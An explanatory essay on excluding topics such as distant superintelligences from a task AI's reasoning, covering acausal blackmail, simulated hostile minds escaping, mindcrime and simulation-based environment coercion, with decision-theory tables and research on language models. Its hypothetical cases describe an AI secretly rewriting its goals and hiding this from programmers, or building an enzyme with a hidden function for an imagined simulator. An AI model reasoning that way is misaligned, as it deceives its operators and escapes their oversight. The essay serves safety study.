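# Keeping a task AI from reasoning about distant superintelligences and other excluded topics

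## What it means to exclude a topic from an AI's thinking

An epistemic exclusion is a design restriction that keeps an AI from modeling some part of reality, or lets it model that part only crudely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the idea in 2015 and 2016 on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that carried much of his writing on AI alignment (the problem of getting advanced AI systems to do what people want). Among other subjects, he wanted to exclude distant superintelligences, which are hypothetical minds far more capable than humans and so remote that they and we may never exchange an ordinary signal.

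Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* lists four dangers that worried Yudkowsky about a powerful AI thinking in detail about a superintelligence that cannot reach us. The AI might model a hostile superintelligence so faithfully that it is in effect running one, which could then find a way out. The AI might start to believe that it is itself a simulation, and that the imagined mind decides what is true of its surroundings. It might give in to blackmail by a mind it has only imagined. Or it might create sentient beings while picturing the civilization they live in. Yudkowsky proposed designing the first advanced AI so that it does not think about aliens at all.

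An AI could start with an ordinary task and reach the subject of distant superintelligences through a series of reasonable steps. Suppose a laboratory asks a very capable AI to design an enzyme that digests a common plastic. Enzymes are proteins, and the AI considers why life on Earth builds nearly all its proteins from the same twenty amino acids. That leads to how life began, then to how often life begins, and then to why we see no aliens if it begins often. This last puzzle is the Fermi paradox, which Arbital gives as an example of where a sufficiently advanced AI would naturally encounter the subject. Some answers to it involve civilizations that have built superintelligences, and to judge those answers the AI has to consider what a superintelligence would do.

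### Task AIs and sovereign AIs

The enzyme designer is a task AI, which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines as an advanced AI that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough in scope to be finished with a bounded amount of effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. Without being asked, a sovereign might decide that plastic waste matters, design the enzyme, release it and move on to the next problem.

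Yudkowsky thought a task AI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can question its users before and during the work, and its tasks end. It needs only as much power as those tasks require, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. A description of "cure cancer without killing the patients" is hard to write, but it is probably shorter than a description of everything people value. In Arbital's wording, building a task AI instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The drawback is moral hazard, because the people giving the orders hold a great deal of power for as long as the AI runs.

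Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed this in the comments. He preferred an AI that predicts what instruction a person would give and acts on the prediction. He argued that it would sometimes misjudge people, but mostly in harmless ways, while an AI that had to wait for real orders would be hopelessly slow. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a sovereign is much harder to build than a cautious task AI. Neither man had a worked-out design. Christiano did name one new catastrophic risk of predicting the user, which was that the AI might think it was in a simulation.

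Yudkowsky's case for exclusion rests on this distinction. According to Arbital, no known task requires an AI short of a sovereign to think about distant superintelligences. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since explaining the Fermi paradox or assessing a suspected alien radio signal would require it. But people choose a task AI's tasks, and they can do those two themselves. The argument requires only that the AI can avoid the subject while doing the jobs for which anyone would build so dangerous a machine, such as developing new medicines or materials. That seems right for the enzyme, because the chemistry of the plastic is the same whatever the AI concludes about aliens. A sovereign that plans for the very long run and over very large distances, however, presumably has to allow for whoever else is out there.

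### The definition

*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a hypothetical limitation that prevents an AI from modeling a particular part of physical or mathematical reality, or lets the AI model it only with a restricted model class that rules out the best possible predictions. Yudkowsky adds that if the limitation is reflectively stable, a term explained below, the AI will also not want to model the excluded part.

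A model, in this sense, is any internal computation that the AI uses to predict or explain something. A model class is the set of models from which it may pick. All straight lines form a model class, for example, and an analyst who may use only straight lines will never fit a curve well, however long the search. The same idea in symbols: let M be all the models of a subject that the AI could build, A the smaller set that its designers allow, and E(m) the prediction error of a model m. The restriction is an exclusion of the weaker kind when

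min E(m) over A > min E(m) over M,

so that the AI does worse on the subject than it could. The stronger kind leaves A empty.

Under the stronger kind of exclusion, the enzyme-designing AI has no hypotheses about alien minds. When its chain of questions reaches the apparent absence of aliens, it stops and returns to the chemistry. Under the weaker kind, it might keep a rough estimate of how many planets bear life, treating it much as an astronomer treats the rate of exploding stars, but it does not model aliens deliberating or predicting what others will do. This leaves it with a poor answer to the Fermi paradox, and it does not look for a better one.

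In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build an AI that excludes a topic from its thinking in a reflectively stable way. Excluding a topic is difficult because facts are connected, which he illustrated with an AI that must never learn what is in your basement and a mathematician that must never know whether 333 is prime. He also thought that the exclusion might not need to be perfect. A designer excludes a topic for a practical reason, and that reason determines how much leakage is tolerable.

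Excluding a topic differs from several more familiar restrictions that resemble it, the simplest of which is withholding data. If the laboratory removed all astronomy from what the AI learns, the AI would know nothing about the night sky. It could still reason from biochemistry to the likelihood of life elsewhere, and it would make full use of any star catalogue it encountered. An AI with an exclusion may already have the catalogue in memory and still not model who might live out there.

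It is also not enough for the AI to refuse to speak about the topic. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may still know how. Similarly, an enzyme-designing AI could leave aliens out of its reports while still thinking about them, and according to Yudkowsky, the thinking causes the damage. *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) states that, in the case of the simulation danger, the immediate harm comes from the AI's own model of the distant mind rather than from the distant mind itself.

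Physical isolation, which the field calls boxing, does not keep a topic out of an AI's thinking. A sealed computer with no network connection controls what goes in and what comes out, but an AI can arrive at the idea of a distant superintelligence by reasoning alone.

Making an AI indifferent to a topic does not necessarily stop it from thinking about that topic. Designers could give the AI goals that place no value on aliens, but it might still model them closely to make accurate predictions. If the model contained a being that could suffer, that being would suffer regardless of the AI's goals. An AI can also come to believe that it is in a simulation without caring about whoever runs it.

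Finally, a designer may forbid the AI from taking certain actions, such as rewriting its own goals or sending out an enzyme design without a signature. Such rules are far easier to state and check than an exclusion, and a sensible laboratory would have them anyway. However, they still allow the AI to think a threat through to the end, and they cover only the responses that somebody foresaw.

### Three ideas behind the argument

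Logical decision theory is a family of theories about how an agent should choose. The older causal decision theory compares the effects of the agent's own act. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* gives a rival principle: choose as if you were controlling the logical output of your decision algorithm, wherever it runs. The standard example is an election that will be decided by 1,000 votes, in which 3,000 people reason about whether to vote exactly as you do. On the causal view, your staying home removes one ballot and doesn't change the result. On the logical view, you are deciding what all 3,000 do, so you should vote. These voters never have to meet, so the theory also matters for minds that exchange no signals. A distant superintelligence and an AI that accurately models its reasoning could be related somewhat as those voters are. The theory also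 applies to threats. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes an organization whose published code shows that it will never give in to blackmail, and whose makers call this plainly rational rather than just a useful quirk.

There is no settled way to calculate with the principle. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of the version that Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, points out that the agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not actually give, and that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to work out probabilities under that supposition. According to Arbital, the scenario does not threaten an AI to the extent that the AI cannot model a dangerous mind or cannot consider logical decision theories.

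Reflective stability concerns what an agent would do with the power to change itself. Arbital's *Reflective stability* calls an agent stable in some respect if, given the choice, it would only build successors that think the same way in that respect. In the example from Yudkowsky (2016), *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want the killings that would follow. An agent that accepts any plan whose expected result is good enough is not stable in its moderation. It would be willing to build another agent like itself, but it might equally build one that pursues the best result however extreme the means, since that too should turn out well enough. A stable agent is not necessarily a good one, since an AI that wants only paperclips is also stable. For an exclusion, the question is whether an enzyme-designing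 AI would leave its own code alone on finding that something in it prevents a good theory of the Fermi paradox. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sets a wider test for safeguards, since a capable AI might also get rid of one by influencing the people in charge of it.

Mindcrime is Bostrom's word for moral harm that takes place inside an AI's computations. Yudkowsky had described the problem in 2008, in *Nonperson Predicates*. An AI that interacts with people will look for models that predict their behavior, including why they say they are conscious, and the most accurate model of a person may be detailed enough to be a person. An AI discards most of the hypotheses it tries, so if it tries a trillion models of this kind, a trillion people may die as it rules them out. The enzyme designer could cause the same harm while reasoning about the Fermi paradox, if it imagined alien societies in enough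 detail that the aliens were conscious. Whether a model can be conscious is an open question in philosophy, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't settle it but relies on our not knowing which models are conscious.

### From the Arbital pages to the 2022 list

*Nonperson Predicates* is also the closest precursor to the exclusion proposal. Yudkowsky wanted a test that always returns 1 for a person and may return either 1 or 0 for anything else, so that a 0 guarantees the thing tested is not a person. An AI with a good set of such tests could exclude from consideration every hypothesis that might be a person. He admitted that he had only trivial tests of this kind. A commenter suggested banning only the simulation of such a hypothesis, so that the AI could still reason about it abstractly. This is close to the later distinction between having no model and having only a crude one.

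The Arbital articles followed seven years later. The definition of epistemic exclusion dates from 28 December 2015, and the argument with Christiano over task AIs was under way that week. By 9 March 2016 Yudkowsky had written the article on simulated copies, where he gave the recommendation in general form, that people should probably try to keep any AI short of a full sovereign from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. A companion article describes a behaviorist AI, which may model minds only in ways its designers have approved, and lists excluding alien civilizations as one aim of the design. The article suggests that aliens are convenient to exclude because none are visible, so little else in the AI's picture of the world should depend on them.

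Christiano was unimpressed by the first of the four dangers, the hostile mind that breaks out of the AI's own model. He wrote that it could matter only if ordinary AI development were so slow that speculating about aliens had become a better route to powerful AI, and development that slow would already have failed for other reasons. He also argued that an AI with that much computing power would be thinking about how to think, so the main question would be whether it judged its own robustness correctly, a problem developers have to solve anyway. His third objection was that safety researchers who raise crazy-sounding concerns on thin grounds make it harder to raise sound ones. Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind a task AI with enormous capacity that by design uses only a fraction of it, and that contains something smaller and hostile with no such restraint. This answers Christiano's first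 objection fairly well, since such a machine could come across aliens without anyone using them as a route to better AI. It is a weaker answer to the objection about robustness. Yudkowsky largely agreed with the third objection, and said he would not lead with this concern when talking to people who already had trouble taking the field seriously.

In 2022 he returned to the subject in a work of collaborative fiction. The people of dath ilan, an invented civilization that takes the dangers of AI seriously, have decided against building a limited AI just in case they need one, but they have worked out the principles they would follow if they had to build one in a hurry. The story lists sixteen. Most belong to what alignment researchers call corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it and switch it off. The last principle is that the AI should understand corrigibility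 well enough to supply whatever its makers forgot, but the fictional designers would leave this one out of a rushed job. The other fifteen can be grouped roughly as follows.

| What the principle governs | Principles | For the enzyme designer |
|---|---|---|
| Which subjects the AI thinks about | Behaviorism, domaining | No detailed models of minds; no wandering from chemistry into astronomy |
| How it thinks | Mild optimization, bounded utilities and probabilities, myopia, separate questioners, conceptual legibility | It stops at an adequate enzyme, looks no further than the present step and works in terms its operators can follow |
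| What it does, and who does it | Low impact, conservatism, operator-looping, shutdownability | It prefers a familiar kind of enzyme, leaves crucial steps to people where it can and builds in a way to halt the work |
| Both thought and action | Taskishness, whitelisting | One bounded job, with approved subjects and approved methods |
| What kind of thing it is | Lack of consciousness, distance from any design that could work against its operators' values | Nobody inside to be harmed; no goal that a small error could turn into its opposite |

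The boundaries are loose. Conservatism, for one, is also supposed to apply to every small step of the AI's reasoning.

Behaviorism descends directly from the Arbital proposal. The entry describes an AI that starts to suspect it is in a box built by hostile aliens, who will punish it unless it shapes its work to influence its operators. Several of the other principles should each keep this from being fatal, but it is better for the AI not to model other minds at all. The reasons closely follow the Arbital list. An accurate model of an ill-behaved mind has to behave badly, and it might break out, leak information, or be conscious. The ban covers minds in general, including hostile aliens. Yudkowsky had already named both human minds and distant alien civilizations as subjects to exclude in 2015, and the behaviorist AI was meant to deal with both.

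Domaining is even broader. The AI should learn only what it needs for its task and keep different fields separate, because much of the danger comes from reasoning that crosses between them. For example, an AI should not consult its model of the operators while designing a molecular tool. Domaining would stop the enzyme-designing AI when its reasoning moved from the chemistry of one protein to the origin of life, long before it reached the Fermi paradox.

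Whitelisting is a general way to draw a boundary, in which designers name what they allow and exclude everything else. If they whitelist topics of thought, nobody has to define "distant superintelligence", because the list can include protein folding and omit aliens. The Arbital article on behaviorist AI had already considered this for a simple AI whose algorithms people know and watch. But it noted that human monitors would have to approve each new subject and might face a request every second.

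*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* credits Yudkowsky with the idea of excluding distant superintelligences from an AI's thinking. It agrees that they will exploit a carelessly designed AI by default and that excluding them is logically possible, but argues that it would be more practical to build an AI that can think about them and resist them.

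## Blackmail by a mind the AI has only imagined

Resisting a distant superintelligence would mostly mean resisting its threats. Ordinary blackmail needs a message, but in the version on Arbital, a mind that cannot send us a signal can still threaten an AI, because the AI works out for itself what that mind would demand. The example there is a paperclip maximizer, a stock figure in alignment writing whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. The AI models this mind and concludes that the maximizer will do something very bad unless the AI immediately rewrites its own goals so as to fill the universe with paperclips, and then hides the change from its programmers. Writers on the subject call such a threat acausal, because there is no causal contact between the two parties.

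The mind cannot reach the laboratory where the enzyme designer runs, so whatever it threatens has to happen where it is. It might, for instance, create a great many people and torment them. Set out in steps, the argument needs four premises:

1. The AI can model a hostile distant mind well enough to work out its demand and how it would punish a refusal.
2. That mind would gain by threatening AIs of this kind.
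3. The AI takes the threat as real, and cares about the harm.
4. The AI's way of making decisions then tells it to give in.

The blackmail fails if any one of its premises is false. An epistemic exclusion stops the argument at the step where the AI models the blackmailer. Most of the objections apply to later steps, and if one of them succeeded, the exclusion would be unnecessary.

### Modeling the mind

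The best-known debate about acausal threats concerns people, and it began with Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment on the forum LessWrong about a future AI that punishes those who foresaw it and did not help to build it. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon (2023) tells frightened readers that such threats do not work on humans, and quotes a 2014 text in which Yudkowsky said he thought nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to expose themselves to this blackmail even if they tried. Raemon adds that a person who vaguely imagines a future AI has not modeled it. Making a specific, conditional deal with such a mind would require simulating it in high resolution, and Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying.

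An anonymous commenter under the post agrees about humans but objects that the argument no longer applies once AIs exist. The objection seems right, because the reassurance depends on how little a human brain can compute, and the enzyme designer may be able to compute far more. Raemon's practical advice, which is to think about something else, applies better to AIs. Thinking about acausal threats is how one gets hurt if they are dangerous, and mostly a waste of time if they are harmless. The same reasoning supports an exclusion, as long as the AI loses little by leaving the subject alone.

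The modeling may also take much less than a planet-sized brain. Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, argues that two civilizations out of contact would have little use for simulating each other, because reasoning about each other is far cheaper. Simulation runs into a regress, since A's copy of B contains B's copy of A, and so on down. A proof can avoid this. Critch's example is a result called Payor's Lemma. Write x for "both sides keep the agreement" and □x for "there is a proof of x". Suppose both sides follow a rule that makes □(□x → x) → x true: if they can prove that a proof of the agreement would lead them to keep it, they keep it. Then x follows in six lines:

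1. x → (□x → x), which holds whatever x is.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because line 1 has a proof, so a proof of x yields a proof of □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the rule itself.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Neither side has run a copy of the other. An unsigned review of Critch's essay agrees that minds in this position would mostly use abstract reasoning, but doubts that proofs are the right model of it, because searching for proofs is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the method far beyond toy games. Extortion also differs from agreement, where the lemma works because both sides have adopted a rule that responds to the proof. No designer has a reason to give a task AI a rule that makes it surrender in response to a proof that it will. Still, if Critch is right about how much computation this reasoning takes, the difficulty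 of simulating another mind gives little protection against blackmail.

Researchers have measured one ability the modeling step requires, reasoning about predictors and copies. The main test is DTBench, a set of 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about what the research group Epoch AI calls Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is informative about what similar agents do. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and he and his colleagues first published on the dataset in 2024. Of the questions, 407 have objectively correct answers, and random guessing scores 40%. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right.

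Arbital named an inability to consider logical decision theories as one thing that would keep an AI safe from these scenarios. Leading language models can consider those theories, so they no longer have that protection. But a Newcomb-like question includes a description of how the other party behaves, whereas the enzyme designer would have to work out, from almost no information, what a superintelligence elsewhere wants. A high score on DTBench is no evidence that it could do this.

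### What the distant mind would gain

The post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* gives an example in which a near-perfect predictor threatens to publish something embarrassing unless you pay $100. The predictor loses a little by making the threat, and would not have made it if it had not predicted that you would pay.

The same calculation applies to a distant mind. Suppose the mind gains 10 units if the AI surrenders, loses 1 by binding itself to a threat, and loses another 3 if it carries the threat out.

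| What the AI would do | Mind's payoff without a threat | Mind's payoff with a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Model the threat and give in | 0 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Model the threat and refuse | 0 | −1 − 3 = −4 |
| Never model the threat | 0 | −1 − 3 = −4 |

The threat is worthwhile only against an AI that models it and would give in, so deliberate ignorance can be a sound strategy. If p is the mind's estimate of the probability that the AI does both, the threat is worthwhile when 9p − 4(1 − p) is above zero, which means p is above 4/13, or about 31%. An enzyme-design AI with a 50% chance of ever thinking of the threat, and a 50% chance of giving in if it does, has a p of 25%. On these numbers the threat isn't worth making, even though neither the exclusion nor the AI's resolve is reliable.

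The result is less reassuring with other numbers. If G is what the blackmailer gains, C what it uses up in committing to the threat and K what it uses up in punishing, a threat is worth making when the exclusion's failure rate exceeds (C + K)/(G + K). For a mind with the resources of a galaxy, C and K might be tiny. If both fall a hundredfold, the threshold drops to about 0.4%, and an exclusion that fails one time in a hundred no longer deters threats against an AI that always yields.

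If there are dealings of this kind at all, Critch expects them to involve a great many civilizations, not just one extortionist and one victim. He thinks these civilizations would develop shared norms, probably including respect for boundaries, and could refuse to trade with any that broke them. Under that norm, a civilization would need our consent before it invaded our surroundings with copies of itself or with other memes. Blackmail through an AI's own thoughts would clearly violate it. The number of distant minds also weakens each threat, because the paperclip maximizer would be only one of many making demands, and the AI cannot fill the universe with what each of them wants.

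The reviewer of Critch's essay finds the idea about boundaries somewhat plausible but far from clear, and notes that Critch has produced little mathematics to support it. Minds that have less to fear from others have less reason to be nice. Humans might be too primitive to count as members of the society, or their treatment of animals might already have marked them as defectors. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey these norms. His argument makes extortion look unusual, which lowers the odds that the enzyme designer would encounter a threat by thinking about distant minds, but it does not rule out that some mind would try.

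### Whether to believe the threat

Once the AI has refused, punishing it uses up resources and gains the blackmailer nothing, so the blackmailer does better to bluff. In 2014, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk. He conceded that some decision theories, including his own, might give a mind a reason to follow through anyway. But that mind would still prefer a victim who believes the threat to one it has to punish, so the victim needs very strong knowledge of the blackmailer to rule out a bluff. Two AIs that both badly wanted to cooperate might acquire such knowledge of each other, but a victim has no reason to try, because succeeding would only make the threat work.

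An AI could, however, give in to a threat that it thinks is probably empty. Suppose that, by its own values, the AI rates the harm of surrender at 10 and the harm of the punishment at 30. If it weighs harms by their probability, it will give in when it puts the chance of punishment above one in three. If the mind threatens something a thousand times worse, the threshold falls to one in 3,000. Bounded utilities, one of the principles from dath ilan, would limit how much a threat's size can make up for its improbability.

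Some evidence also suggests that language models accept a link with another mind on weak evidence. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the instructions left similarity out, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a score, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change came well before 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but progressively less at higher scores.

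Three of the models sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise, and models that read another model's reasoning consistently judged it highly similar to their own. Kundu and colleagues took only ten samples per setting, and a game between equals differs greatly from a threat by a superintelligence. But an AI that judges most of the reasoning it reads to be like its own could also overestimate its connection to a mind it has only imagined.

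### Whether to give in

How an AI responds to a threat it believes depends on its decision theory. An AI that follows causal decision theory pays an ordinary blackmailer because the payment buys silence, but it ignores a distant one because nothing it does has any effect where that blackmailer is. An AI that follows evidential decision theory, the main academic rival, chooses whichever act would be the best news about how things will turn out. If it is convinced that the distant mind punishes all who refuse, it gives in, because giving in would be good news about whether it will be punished.

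Under functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's version of logical decision theory, the best response to blackmail depends on the blackmailer. If a mind threatens only those who would give in, the best policy is to refuse, because the threat is then never made. But refusing prevents nothing if the mind punishes everyone who refuses, and giving in can then be the better policy. Much therefore depends on which side fixes its policy first, a contest known as a commitment race.

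Language models have moved toward decision theories under which such a threat is at least coherent. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which one box holds $1,000 and a second holds $1,000,000 if a very good predictor foresaw that you would take only the second. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in them. Its rivals, including evidential decision theory, recommend taking only the second. Every model took one box in informal tests from June 2025, and again when *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* repeated the tests with newer models in early 2026. Oesterheld and his colleagues had already found in 2024 that models with a better grasp of decision theory tended to favor the evidential answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 confirms this for the company's recent models,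 and adds that both their understanding of decision theory and their preference for the evidential answer increase when they spend longer thinking.

On closer inspection, Anthropic found that the preference may be for functional decision theory, which usually agrees with evidential decision theory on this dataset. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 explicitly worked out which answer functional decision theory or a closely related theory gives. In 90 of them it concluded that the functional and evidential answers were the same, and it chose that answer every time. In the other 12 it concluded that functional decision theory gave the same answer as causal decision theory, and it chose that answer ten times.

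One of those cases was a blackmail problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). A perfect predictor sends a letter in exactly two situations: no scandal is coming and the agent will pay $100 million, or a scandal that costs $150 million is coming and the agent will refuse to pay. When the letter arrives, evidential decision theory recommends paying because payment would be evidence that there is no scandal, even though it has no influence on the scandal. If scandals come 1% of the time, an agent that always refuses loses $1.5 million on average. An agent that always pays loses $100.5 million on average, because it loses the same amount to scandals and also pays $100 million in the other 99% of cases. Mythos 5 refused to pay, but it also recognized the problem and recalled the published answer, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of the test may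 have played a part.

Training can change these leanings. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played against copies of itself. Two cooperators earned 1 point each, two defectors earned nothing, and a defector facing a cooperator earned 2 points while the cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled sixteen answers at a time, graded each by its average result against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If eight of the sixteen cooperate, a defector averages about 1.07 points and a cooperator about −0.07, so the training rewards defection even though a group of pure cooperators would earn 1 point each.

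After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On the DTBench questions about attitudes, 24 answers switched from evidential to causal and two switched the other way. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. The experimenters think it very unlikely that companies train on anything so direct, but they suspect that broader training with many agents could shift models in the same direction. A developer might therefore make an AI more or less open to acausal threats without having considered this.

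Supporters of functional decision theory would say a well-designed agent ignores threats. Wolfgang Schwarz, the decision theorist who wrote *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks this is insane advice for someone who already faces a blackmailer and can avoid ruin by paying a dollar. He grants that known refusers attract less blackmail, and that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should consider this. But the engineer could get the same result from a vengeful causal agent, one that would rather bring the blackmailer down than pay. And if somebody sets out to punish agents that use functional decision theory, an engineer would be wise not to build such an agent.

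For a task AI, the engineer's point of view is what counts, because its designers settle how it decides before any threat comes up. From that point of view, Schwarz and Yudkowsky disagree fairly little, since both would want an agent that others expect to refuse a blackmailer's demands. But Schwarz's alternative, a vengeful agent, suits this case badly, because the AI cannot take revenge on a mind it cannot reach, and few laboratories would want a vengeful AI anyway.

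To refuse threats, the AI must also be able to recognize them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as an announcement that, unless the target gives something up, the threatener will do something harmful that it would otherwise have no interest in doing. Recognizing a threat therefore depends on knowing what the threatener would otherwise have done. Without that baseline, *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* argues, abstaining from harm looks exactly like doing good. We usually have a fair idea of what a human blackmailer would do if blackmail were impossible. But the AI has to take the baseline for an imagined mind from its own model of that mind, and a small error in the model could make extortion look like a fair trade. Refusal doesn't guarantee safety either, because a threatener who misjudged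 the target may carry out the threat anyway. This is one reason to look for designs that redirect threats toward something harmless.

### A hostile mind running inside the AI

Blackmail requires only that the AI correctly conclude what a hostile mind would do. Arbital also warns that the AI might reach its conclusions by simulating such a mind, which might then escape. The article holds that the rule against having hostile superintelligences anywhere near us should cover simulated ones too. It says only that the escape could happen in "any number of possible ways", but two are easy to imagine. Because the AI acts on predictions it gets from the simulation, a simulated mind that understood its situation could choose its behavior to steer the AI. A sufficiently capable mind might also find a flaw in the software that separates it from the rest of the system.

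Christiano called this concern "really unconcerning" on Arbital. The reply to him was about an AI that uses only a fraction of its capacity. Suppose, for example, that the enzyme designer runs on hardware that could support a superintelligence, but uses 1% of it because its goals call for no more. A hostile mind simulated within that 1% would not share those goals, so if it gained control, it would have no reason to leave the other 99% idle. According to the reply, if developers channel an AI's abilities in this way and ignore the problem, "of course the AI just blows up anyway".

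The strength of the reply depends on where the limit is. If the designers had restricted the AI by giving it less hardware, the simulated mind would have even less, because it would run on only part of the AI's machine. Christiano's other point is that the AI has to judge its own robustness correctly. An AI that knew which computations were unsafe for it could decline to run them, but this self-imposed exclusion would be only as good as the AI's judgment of its own weaknesses.

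Critch's point about computation made blackmail look easier, but it is reassuring here. If abstract reasoning about distant minds takes much less computation than simulating them, an AI will seldom have reason to run a whole mind to make a prediction. The two dangers also call for different exclusions. A rule that permits only crude models would prevent a working superintelligence from appearing inside the AI, but a crude model containing only a demand and a punishment might be enough for blackmail.

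### Mindcrime

An AI can commit mindcrime without modeling anything hostile. Suppose the enzyme designer, still puzzling over the Fermi paradox, models 10,000 possible histories of civilizations with a billion inhabitants each. If the inhabitants are detailed enough to be conscious, it has created ten trillion conscious beings. It would also have reason to favor histories with wars and extinctions, which could help explain why we see no other civilizations, and the inhabitants would have to live through those disasters.

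None of the defenses against blackmail would help these beings. An AI that refuses every threat and contains nothing capable of escaping could still create and destroy them while designing an excellent enzyme, and its operators might never find out. This is a moral reason for the exclusion, and it holds even if every premise of the blackmail argument is false. It applies only if the AI models individuals, which a rough estimate of how many civilizations survive does not require. An AI restricted to such estimates would harm nobody, but its designers would have to decide how much detail to allow without knowing at what point a model becomes a person.

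## How imagined simulators could change what an AI believes

An AI that can create minds inside its own computations may also wonder whether it exists inside someone else's. That doubt makes it possible to steer the AI without a threat, through environment coercion, which means changing what an AI believes about its surroundings by giving it reason to think it is one of many simulated copies. Whoever runs the copies decides what is true around them, so an AI that believes it is a copy will act on whatever it thinks the simulator has arranged. It still pursues its ordinary goal and makes no concession to anyone.

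Suppose the goal of the enzyme designer is to give its programmers what they really meant when they asked for an enzyme. Alignment researchers call this kind of goal "do what I mean", and its attraction is that the AI looks past a badly worded order to the intention behind it. To do that, the AI has to work out who caused the keystrokes it receives and what they wanted. Yudkowsky thought this left the AI open to an attack, which can be set out in six steps:

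1. The AI considers that a superintelligence with an interest in what happens on Earth may exist somewhere.
2. It reasons that such a mind could cheaply run a great many copies of AIs like itself, all receiving the same keystrokes.
3. Nothing it observes, and nothing it finds by examining itself, tells it whether it is the original or a copy.
4. It concludes that it is probably a copy, because the copies are so numerous.
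5. In a copy's world the simulator caused the keystrokes, so the "programmer" whose wishes count is the simulator, or a puppet at a simulated keyboard.
6. The AI works out what the simulator wants and does it.

If the AI was the original and not a simulated copy, it has built an enzyme in a real laboratory to the specifications of a mind that has never communicated with anyone there.

Yudkowsky expected the attack to work by default under three conditions. The AI must reason about the causes of its inputs using what he calls naturalized induction, or something similar. This means it regards itself as a physical process somewhere in the world and tries to work out which one it is. It must also think that distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theory and care about what happens to our part of the universe. Finally, its goals must be ones that a new belief about its surroundings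 can redirect.

The distant mind never learns what the AI concluded, so it has a reason to run copies only if it regards its own choice as linked to the choice that the AI's model of it makes, as it would under logical decision theory. On that view, a small amount of computing might gain it control of everything the AI could later influence. The simulator would do even better if the AI expected the copies and nobody ran any. In the comments on his article, Yudkowsky argued that an AI too shrewd to fall for this would give the simulator a reason to run the copies after all, which would make the AI's belief correct.

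The condition about goals matters for an AI that wants only to reduce the tonnage of plastic in the oceans of the original Earth. If it is a copy, nothing it does affects that tonnage, so it can act as though it were the original no matter how confident it is that it is a copy. A simulator could sway it only by offering a reward outside the simulation. The enzyme designer's goals are not tied to the original Earth in this way. They depend on who its programmers are, and the simulator can settle that by running the copies. Yudkowsky contrasted beliefs of this sort with signals the AI receives directly, such as a stop switch, which operators can press whatever the AI believes about them.

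### Counting the copies

Whether a large number of copies should make the AI think it is one of them depends on a disputed rule about probability. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.001 to there being a simulator, and expects a simulator to run a million copies. One way to proceed is to weight each possible world by how many instances of the AI it contains:

- no simulator: 0.999 × 1 = 0.999
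- a simulator: 0.001 × 1,000,001 ≈ 1,000

The AI's credence that it is a copy is then 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. If it does not weight worlds this way, the world with a simulator keeps its probability of 0.001, and the AI's credence that it is a copy is 0.001 × 1,000,000/1,000,001, or about 0.001.

Suppose the AI must choose between the enzyme its operators asked for and a version with a hidden second function that it believes a simulator wants. The scores below measure how well each choice gives the "programmers" what they meant, with a heavy penalty for hiding a function from real people.

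| | The AI is the original | The AI is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme as the operators asked | 10 | 0 |
| Enzyme with the hidden function | −90 | 10 |

At a credence of 0.999, the honest enzyme has an expected score of 0.01 and the altered one 9.9, so the AI builds the altered one. At 0.001, the honest enzyme scores 9.99 and the altered one −89.9. The choice flips at a credence of 10/11, or about 91%. The two AIs have the same evidence and goal and differ only in how they count.

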